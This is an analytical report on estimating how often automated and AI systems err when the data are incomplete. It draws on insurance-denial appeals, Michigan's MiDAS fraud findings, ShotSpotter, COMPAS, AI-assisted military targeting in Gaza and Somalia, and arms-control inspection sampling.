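| How much likelier wrongly denied patients are to appeal (r) | Share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 95% |
| 5 times | 79% |
| 20 times | 49% |
| 50 times | 28% |
| 92 times | 17% |

In the last row, every wrongly denied patient appeals, so r can't be any higher. The appeal data fit every row equally well. But even if wrongly denied patients were 20 times as likely to appeal as correctly denied patients, almost half of the denials would have been wrong.

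### The figures in the nH Predict lawsuit

The plaintiffs' 0.2% appeal rate comes from a different insurance market. They cite *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, in which KFF, a health policy research group, studied plans sold through the government website HealthCare.gov. In Medicare Advantage, patients appeal denied requests at nearly 60 times that rate.

The origin of the 90% figure is less clear. The plaintiffs allege it "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but have not yet proved it. In its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), UnitedHealth denied the allegation and said the figure seemed to relate to Medicare Advantage plans across the market, including other companies'.

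The company also denies that the model makes the decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only physicians at its subsidiary naviHealth can deny care, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators, who can approve care but not deny it, use the model to plan discharges and help decide when to review a patient's stay. The company says coordinators have not used it since May 2023 for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. If so, the inspector general's figures from June 2024 measure errors in a process that no longer used nH Predict.

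In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) describes the remaining question as whether UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. A verdict could therefore settle whether the model replaced doctors without showing how many denials were wrong.

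The same order requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, why it was developed and how an internal AI board oversaw it. The company can withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind the model. The plaintiffs' lawyers may learn much more than other outsiders, but they won't be able to test the model.

The case has not reached trial, and the court has not decided whether it can proceed as a class action on behalf of other patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class-action status and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

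A congressional inquiry may produce better data. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices it had issued ending coverage of nursing-facility stays, how many patients appealed and how many won. Those figures would cover the decisions for which naviHealth still uses the model. The senators also asked how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice, because a patient who must appeal repeatedly can account for several wrong decisions.

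The subcommittee had earlier found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. The increase suggests that the purchase changed how the insurer made decisions, but it doesn't show that the model caused the change or how many of the additional denials were wrong.

### Appeals across Medicare Advantage

The latest national figures that include an appeal rate are for 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients appealed 11.5% of these denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore reversed about 380,000 denials at least in part, and patients did not appeal more than 3.6 million.

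KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for three types of facility. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Type of request | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Wrong denials, no assumption about the rest | Upper limit if the rest were wrong no more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9%–98% | 81% |
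| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17%–99% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13%–82% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13%–77% | 36% |

Nursing-facility denials have the highest lower bound on the error rate, but insurers denied only 12% of nursing-facility requests, compared with 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals. Wrong denials therefore made up at least 2% of all nursing-facility requests and at least 8% of all long-term care hospital requests.

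The lower bound also depends heavily on how many people appeal. Patients of the insurer Kaiser appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, which gives a lower bound of 0.8%. This is weak evidence that Kaiser made few errors, because patients appealed so few denials.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that patients of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers won 67% of appeals over standard requests in 2025. An analyst can't calculate either bound from this figure because the rules don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals. If patients again appealed 11.5% of denials, the lower bound would be about 8%.

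All these ranges assume that reviewers decide appeals correctly. KFF gives two reasons why a successful appeal may not reveal an error. The original request may have lacked documents that the patient supplied later, so the insurer could have been right to deny it on the evidence it had. The insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid an independent review, which is automatic if it upholds the denial. Losing that review can hurt a plan's official quality rating. If half of the nursing-facility reversals were for such reasons, the lower bound would fall from 17% to under 9%. If reviewers also wrongly upheld some denials, the true rate could be above the upper bound.

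### What a random sample adds

A random sample of denials avoids the bias that arises because people choose whether to appeal. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general's staff and medical reviewers examined denials themselves. According to a summary co-written by Pandya, the sample was 247 prior-authorisation denials, randomly selected from those that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them.

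Treating the 247 checked cases as a simple random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 17%, which is about eight percentage points wide. The roughly 470,000 appeals in 2024 left a range of 88 points.

The 13% figure and a success rate on appeal of more than 80% can both be right. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won over 80% of those appeals, so at least 6% of all denials were reversed. If 13% of all denials were wrong, only about 8% of the unappealed ones were wrong. Wrongly denied patients would then have been at least 27 times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones.

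Selection this strong is possible, because doctors may know which denials are worth appealing. But many of the reversed denials may not have been errors by the inspector general's test, or the insurers in the sample may have differed from the national average. In any case, the review is good evidence against treating the success rate of appeals as the error rate of all denials.

None of these figures isolates decisions in which AI played a part:

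| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over 90% of denials reversed | Alleged of nH Predict, but possibly based on the whole market |
| 0.2% of denials appealed | All denied in-network claims in HealthCare.gov plans, 2021 |
| 11.5% appealed, 80.7% of appeals won | All Medicare Advantage prior-authorisation denials, 2024 |
| 18% appealed, 95% of appeals won | All nursing-facility admission denials by 19 insurers, June 2024 |
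| 13% met coverage rules | All prior-authorisation denials by 15 insurers, one week in June 2019 |

The inspector general's report also gives a 97% success rate for appeals against naviHealth's nursing-facility denials. This rate covers the company's decisions and doesn't isolate the effect of its model, nH Predict. The 2019 sample is even less relevant to the lawsuit, because naviHealth only started working for UnitedHealthcare that July. To estimate the model's effect, an auditor would need a random sample of denials, with records of what nH Predict recommended and whether staff saw the recommendation.

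### Michigan's automated fraud findings

A later review in Michigan did isolate automated decisions. The state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to look for benefit fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers' records and sent questionnaires to people whose records did not match. If someone did not reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

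At first, outsiders had only individual cases. Lawyers and law students at the University of Michigan represented people who said they had done nothing wrong, and claimants and a trade union sued the agency in federal court in 2015. These cases showed that the procedure could produce false findings, but not how often. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they no longer used. Some learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund, after the deadline for an appeal. If 10% had appealed and 90% of those who appealed had won, the share of wrong findings could have been anywhere from 9% to 99%.

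In December 2016 the agency reported that it had re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and that 20,965 of the cases, or 93%, were not fraud. Because the agency checked these cases whether or not the claimant had appealed, the error rate can be given as a single figure instead of a range. The agency also had little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

According to figures from 2017, 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 93% of the first 22,427. If those first cases were among the 40,195, only about 74% of the rest were wrong, so the first batch was not representative. The agency also reversed 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. This lower rate doesn't necessarily measure the benefit of human involvement, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

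Both percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all the claims MiDAS screened. A person cleared of fraud could still owe money because of an honest mistake. Re-examining the people MiDAS accused could not show how many fraudsters it had missed.

### Gunshot alerts that nobody can confirm

Follow-up checks are harder to interpret when the evidence may have disappeared. ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire in cities. Software classifies the sounds, company employees review them, and police receive an alert if a sound seems to be a shot. The company, now named SoundThinking, has advertised 97% accuracy, with false alarms making up about 0.5%. City audits have found evidence of a shooting or gun crime after only a small share of alerts.

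Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. They recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding these raises the share to 10.9%.

The company and the inspector general applied different tests. To get the 97% figure, the company counted an alert as correct unless a police customer reported an error. Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy the company hired, used those reports to confirm the calculation. But officers who find an empty street may not know whether there was a shot, and have little reason to report an error. If police reported only one false alarm in 20, a reported false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean a true rate of 10%.

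The Chicago figure has the opposite weakness, because an alert without evidence is not necessarily a false alarm. Officers may find nothing because the shooter has driven away, nobody was hit, someone has picked up the cartridge cases, or the gun was a revolver, which doesn't eject them.

New York City's comptroller published an audit in 2024 that separated these possibilities. For June 2023 it gave the police's classification of 940 alerts:

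| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, meaning police concluded there was no shooting | 47 | 5% |

The unconfirmed alerts are like denials that nobody appealed. If all of them were real shots, 5% of the 940 alerts were false, and if none were, 87% were false. Counting every alert as correct unless police rejected it would give an accuracy of 95%, close to the company's figure, while counting only confirmed shootings would give 13%.

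Knowing the sensitivity of the police check, meaning how often police find evidence after real gunfire, would narrow the range. If police never confirm a false alarm, the share of alerts that are real equals the share police confirm divided by this sensitivity. If police found evidence after half of all real shots, only 26% of New York's alerts would have been real. For 97% to have been real, police must have found evidence after only about 13% of shots. An auditor could estimate the sensitivity by checking what officers found at places where a security camera had recorded gunfire, provided those places were similar to the rest of the city. Test shots at known times and places could show how many shots the system misses, but not how many fireworks it mistakes for gunfire.

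### COMPAS and selective labels

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from seeing whether it was right. COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to assess defendants, scores how likely a person is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with public criminal records to see who faced new charges within two years, which let them test the tool without access to its formula.

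ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk assessment tool had rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings can be true because the first compares people who did not reoffend, while the second compares people with the same score.

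A defendant in jail has little opportunity to commit a new crime outside. This is an example of what researchers call the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label, that an analyst can use to judge the decision. ProPublica counted people as not reoffending only if they had spent at least two years outside custody. This avoids treating prisoners as law-abiding, but it leaves out people the courts locked up for long periods, who may differ from those the courts released.

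Suppose a tool rates 500 defendants as high risk. A judge releases 200 of them, and 80 of those reoffend. The observed reoffending rate is 40%, but nobody knows how many of the other 300 would have reoffended if released. If none would have, the rate for all 500 would be 16%, and if all would have, it would be 76%. These bounds are calculated the same way as those for appeals, with release in place of an appeal and reoffending in place of a reversal.

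The bias probably runs in the opposite direction here from appeals, where the corresponding assumption made the observed success rate an upper limit. If judges detain the people who seem most dangerous, those in jail would probably have reoffended at least as often as those released. The observed 40% is then a lower limit, so the range is 40% to 76%. A review like Michigan's is also impossible, because no inspector can look up what a detained person would have done if released.

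New criminal charges are also an imperfect label, because some crimes never lead to a charge and police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Mistakes in preparing the data can add more bias. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Correcting this lowered the reoffending rate in the data from 45% to 36%, but left the comparison between black and white defendants who did not reoffend essentially unchanged.

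Differences between judges can reduce the problem. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues start with defendants released by the most lenient judges, because more of those judges' cases have known outcomes. They then remove the defendants an algorithm rates most dangerous until the share released matches that of a stricter judge, and compare how often the remaining defendants reoffend with how often those released by the stricter judge do. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, as they do when courts assign cases at random.

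A similar approach could improve estimates from appeals. A charity could offer a random sample of patients with denied claims free help to appeal, so that far more of them do. If 90% of the sample appealed and 40% of those won, between 36% and 46% of all denials would have been wrong, provided the reviewers decided correctly.

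## Separating the AI's errors from human ones in military targeting

Michigan's unemployment agency could give separate error rates for automated fraud findings and for those involving staff because it knew which findings were automated. Armed forces rarely disclose which of their strikes used AI. Outsiders can estimate how many civilians a campaign killed, but that total combines deaths from the AI's errors with deaths from the errors and deliberate choices of the people who used it.

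### One total, three unknowns

In a campaign where AI helps to select some of the targets,

civilian deaths = people wrongly identified as targets + bystanders + deaths in strikes where AI played no part

The first two terms cover AI-assisted strikes. Bystanders are civilians who die because they are near the target. The officers who approve a strike may expect and accept these deaths, or misjudge who is nearby. When the mistaken target is a building, all deaths inside it count in the first term. The deaths at the school in Minab would count there if AI helped select the building, and in the third term if it did not.

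Suppose a campaign killed 5,000 civilians and included 2,000 AI-assisted strikes, each of which killed the one person it targeted. All of these combinations fit:

| Targets wrongly identified | Deaths of wrongly identified people | Bystanders killed per AI-assisted strike | Bystander deaths | Deaths in strikes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1.5 | 3,000 | 1,980 |
| 10% | 200 | 1.5 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
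| 50% | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2,200 | 1,800 |

The error rate in the last row is 50 times that in the first, but the death toll is the same. The first term also understates the number of deaths from misidentification. In the middle row, about 300 of the 3,000 bystanders died beside someone who should not have been a target, so wrong identifications led to about 500 deaths, not just the 200 in the first term.

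### Lavender's reported error rate

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’* (2024), relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for its account of the system. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. Its list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The data behind the system included some civil defence workers, which could have led it to mark others in similar jobs.

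The officers said that about 10% of the marks were errors, which would be about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. That is less than 0.2% of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants. Neither figure measures how many of the 3,700 the army attacked.

The 10% error rate for Lavender comes from insiders. By Abraham's account, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked. If the sample was 300, sampling error alone gives a range of about 7% to 14%. A larger problem is that the staff had to decide who belonged to Hamas. If they relied on the same intelligence as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant, since the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

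In the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was male. This check can't catch a man Lavender wrongly marked. Suppose ten of every 100 people it marks are errors, and one of those ten is a woman. The check removes her and leaves nine errors among 99 people, or 9%. A thorough review that caught eight of the ten would leave two among 92, or 2%. Lavender's own error rate would be 10% in both cases.

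The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the military said the computer's output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. The dispute is therefore about what the system did and how far officers relied on it.

### The civilian share of deaths in Gaza

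In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database of militants. It listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025, when the Gaza health ministry's count of all deaths was about 53,000. If the list was complete, 17% of the dead were fighters and 83% were civilians. The military told The Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not specify which ones.

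The 83% might seem to contradict an error rate of 10%, but the two measure different things. Suppose Lavender had selected the target of every strike, and each strike killed its target and b bystanders on average. If a share e of the targets were civilians, then

civilian share of deaths = 1 − (1 − e) ÷ (1 + b)

An 83% civilian share then fits an error rate of zero with 4.9 bystanders per strike, 10% with 4.3, 50% with 1.9, or 83% with none. Strikes that did not use Lavender widen the range further, because they could account for many of the deaths, civilian or militant.

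The 83% figure is uncertain. The database would omit fighters whom Israeli intelligence had not named, and if 6,000 of them were among the dead, the civilian share would fall to 72%. The health ministry's count was probably also too low, which would raise the civilian share if most of the uncounted dead were civilians. If the database and Lavender used the same intelligence, a civilian whom both listed as a militant would count as a dead fighter, and an analyst could not detect the error from the data.

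### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Comparing deaths before and after a military adopts AI avoids having to divide a single total between AI and human errors. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), from a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, makes this comparison for US strikes in Somalia. Project Maven is a US military programme whose early AI models detected people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, its AI reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017.

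Shabibi used Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the article:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
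| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

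The rise in harm per strike could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two shares runs from about 0.7 to 2.9, so the share of strikes that harmed civilians could have fallen by about a quarter or nearly tripled.

### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The former special operations commander Donald Bolduc told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically" and that Africa Command carried out strikes it would previously have rejected. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command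 approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

Shabibi names these changes as other possible causes. The rule change alone could reproduce the whole pattern. The old rules covered about 15 months of the earlier period, and the new rules covered the other nine months and all of the later period. Suppose 25 of the 64 earlier strikes took place under the old rules and 5% of those harmed civilians, compared with 20% of all strikes under the new rules. Nine of the 64 earlier strikes would then have harmed civilians, or one in seven, compared with one in five in the later period, even if Maven had no effect.

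An analyst could remove this problem by starting the earlier period in March 2017. But that would leave only nine months of strikes to compare with the later period, and the result would be even less precise.

Coverage also changed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. Airwars later took over and refined the data. The Nation's *Death From Above* reported that Amnesty published evidence in March 2019 of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, after investigating only part of the country near Mogadishu. Those 14 deaths are more than half the minimum for the two years before Maven, so a single field investigation can change the comparison considerably. If outsiders learned of 50% of harmful strikes before December 2017 and 70% afterwards, the true shares would be about 28% and 29%.

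Better coverage of harmless strikes has the opposite effect. If Africa Command announced a larger share of its strikes in the later period, the list would include more harmless ones, which would lower the later rate.

The comparison also seems to include weakly supported allegations. Airwars' page on Somalia gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents it graded "confirmed" or "fair". The two periods compared cover only four years, but their combined minimum is 104. Unless Airwars has since added or upgraded many incidents, some of the 104 deaths must come from lower-graded incidents, such as those with a single source. If single-source claims became more common as more people went online, recorded harm would rise even if the strikes hadn't changed.

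Finally, the AI arrived before anyone began to rely on it. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that the special operations troops in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. Some of the 153 later strikes therefore probably did not use Maven, which would make any effect of the AI, good or bad, look smaller than it was.

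### What "no evidence" of a reduction means

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven failed to reduce harm. If the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14% to 25%, and Maven brought it down to 20%, Airwars would have recorded the same numbers.

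The figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. Shabibi acknowledges that it is almost impossible to establish the AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Supporters of the technology have the same problem. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the programme's main software platform, the Maven Smart System, called the system critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Pentagon, Palantir's customer, holds the records that could test this claim.

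Any answer also depends on whether we measure harm per strike or total harm. Maven's purposes include finding more targets and speeding up strikes. If it succeeded, it added to the number of strikes, and dividing deaths by strikes removes that effect. An AI system that made each strike 20% less deadly but doubled the number of strikes would increase deaths by 60%.

### Designs that could isolate the AI's effect

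A stronger study would compare places that adopted the AI with places that had not yet done so. The difference between their trends gives the estimated effect:

effect = (after − before, where forces adopted the AI) − (after − before, where they did not)

If the share of harmful strikes rose from 14% to 20% where forces used Maven, and from 12% to 19% elsewhere, the estimated effect of Maven would be a reduction of one percentage point (6 − 7). The identifying assumption is that without Maven, the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups. This is more plausible if both groups worked under the same targeting rules and outsiders covered their strikes equally well.

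Iraq and Syria cannot serve as the comparison for Somalia, because Manson dates Maven's introduction in all three countries to the same month. Kraus reports that the programme reached more than 60 sites during 2018, so sites that received it late could in principle be compared with those that received it early. An analyst would need to know when and where Maven was introduced and how many strikes each site supported.

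A simple comparison needs about 600 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20%. The US made at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and November 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). But Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, so analysts have to rely even more on outside reports of harm.

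*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in the war against Iran. That is more than enough strikes to study, but hardly any were made without Maven, so there is little to compare them with. "Supported" could also mean anything from displaying a map to proposing the target. A useful record would show what the AI recommended for each strike, who saw the recommendation and whether they followed it.

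Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms, if any, played a part in incidents of civilian harm. A comparison would also need data on strikes that harmed no civilians, but a random sample of those would be enough, so the military wouldn't have to disclose every strike. Suppose AI was involved in 30 of 40 harmful strikes and in 20 of 40 randomly chosen harmless ones. The odds ratio is (30 ÷ 10) ÷ (20 ÷ 20) = 3, which suggests that harm was more common when forces used AI. The result could still be misleading if they used AI mostly in towns, where any strike is more dangerous for civilians.

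The prospects for such records have worsened. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database.

### The strike of 2 February 2024

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether AI played a part even in a single strike that the military has investigated. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

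Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that its reporters and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI was to blame. A spokesperson first answered that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

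The first answer is weak evidence that AI played no part. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to select the target, so such an assessment would show no sign of AI even if it had been used. Moore's statement doesn't prove that AI did play a part, because she was describing the operation as a whole.

Even if the strike used AI, al-Rawi's death might not be the AI's error. The car may have been the intended target, and al-Rawi a bystander whom the officers failed to notice or whose death they accepted. An analyst would have to know whether anyone used the algorithm and what it detected.

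Outsiders also disagree about AI's role in the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that an algorithm may have matched the victims' behaviour to a pattern associated with car bombs. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven played no part in the strike.

Uncertainty about which strikes used AI weakens a comparison even when there are many strikes. Suppose 20% of strikes with AI harm civilians and 10% of those without it do. If 30% of the strikes in each group are mislabeled, the analyst will see rates of 17% and 13%, a difference of four points instead of ten.

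### Judging the whole decision process

Some researchers argue that looking for the AI's share of the blame is a mistake. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it includes AI. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit existing beliefs, contributed to the Kabul strike.

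People and machines can also produce errors together that neither would have produced alone. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes displayed an Iranian passenger plane with the icon of a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the icon, including the plane's size, but they trusted the icon and shot the plane down, killing 290 people. Both the system's mistake and the crew's failure to correct it were necessary for the deaths to occur.

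An AI system can contribute to civilian deaths without making an error. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, as Shabibi recounts from Manson's book. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it. They might never have noticed the vehicle without Maven.

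Assessing the whole process also suits the evidence outsiders can obtain. A survey of strike sites, like Khan and Gopal's in Iraq, can estimate how often a military's strikes kill civilians even if the surveyors don't know which software the military used. The estimate reflects the combined effect of the targeting rules, the intelligence, the AI and the human review, and the military is responsible for all of them.

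But the harm rate of the whole process doesn't measure the AI's contribution. If 20% of strikes kill civilians, that figure doesn't show whether removing the AI would raise it to 25% or lower it to 15%, or whether giving officers ten minutes per target instead of 20 seconds would help more. It also can't support or refute one Maven team member's claim that the Kabul victims would have lived if the military had deployed the AI on its drone feeds sooner.

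A military could run an exercise to measure how the AI's detections affect analysts' error rate. It could give analysts recorded footage of people and vehicles whose identity is known, show the AI's detections to a randomly chosen half of the analysts, and compare how often each half picks a wrong target. To reflect war, the exercise would have to allow analysts no more time per target than they have during a real campaign.

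## Arms-control verification: what limited inspection adds

An operator that wants to hide its system's errors can defeat most of the statistical methods for counting them. If a system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, deleting the records of those decisions makes it look perfect. Capture-recapture works best when records go missing by accident. An operator concealing errors would delete the records of errors that left no trace elsewhere, and the method failed in Theodoro's simulations when records were lost in that way.

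The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) describes a cautious working hypothesis that the other side would break an arms-control treaty if it were confident enough of not getting caught. Rival states therefore agree to a few checks that the inspected side can't predict, while keeping most of their secrets.

### Checking a declared inventory

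The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear plants to check that states do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Under this system, known as safeguards, a state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material that appears to be missing from a plant is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), inspectors test whether the missing amount is larger than measurement error could explain, usually with a limit of two or three standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 5 kg and the limit is two standard deviations, or 10 kg, a plant could lose 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, without failing the test.

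A plant could also leave the accounts unchanged and empty some of the containers. The accounts would then balance, and inspectors could discover the theft only by measuring the containers themselves. The IAEA calculates how many to check with the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, so that taking 8 kg means emptying four. The IAEA's three usual levels of detection then require these samples:

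| Chance of detecting the theft | Containers to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 50% | 32 |
| 90% | 88 |

A more careful thief would take 0.1 kg from each of 80 containers. Even a sample of 11 would almost certainly include at least one of them, but a quick test would not detect that 5% of its contents were missing. Inspectors therefore use quick tests on some containers and slower, more precise ones on others.

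Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last inspection, so inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. They must measure the contents before sealing it, though, because the seal doesn't show what is inside. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, so inspectors measure the contents again to find out whether anything is missing.

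Inspectors make some visits at short notice on random dates. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator submits operating data almost as events happen, in what the IAEA calls mailbox declarations, so it is too late to adjust the figures when an inspector arrives. Inspectors may also visit several plants at once, so that operators can't move material between plants to have it counted twice.

Inspectors wipe surfaces in a building with clean cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory. Particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across can show what kind of uranium or plutonium people have handled there, including material the state never declared.

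### How many files an auditor has to check

An auditor could check an AI operator's files in the same way. If a share f of the files is false and the auditor picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false file is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of files that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of files hardly affects how many need checking. If 1% of the files are false, the IAEA's formula gives 296 checks for 10,000 files and 299 for ten million. The number is roughly 3 ÷ f, where f is the fraction of files that are false. This is the rule of three for driverless cars, solved for the number of checks instead of the failure rate.

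The table assumes that the auditor recognises every false file. If reviewers notice only 80% of them, finding a 1% share takes 373 checks. Wrongly rejecting genuine files matters just as much. If reviewers do this to 1% of genuine files, an honest operator has a 95% chance of being falsely accused at least once in 299 checks. The IAEA sets its statistical tests to keep false alarms rare, often at about 1%, and investigates a discrepancy before drawing a conclusion.

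Detecting a violation is much easier than estimating a rate. One confirmed forgery can show that an operator broke an agreement, but every AI system makes some wrong decisions, so finding one reveals little about how often the system errs. If an auditor checks 299 decisions and finds three wrong, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Narrowing the interval to between 0.8% and 1.2% would take about 9,500 checks, 32 times as many.

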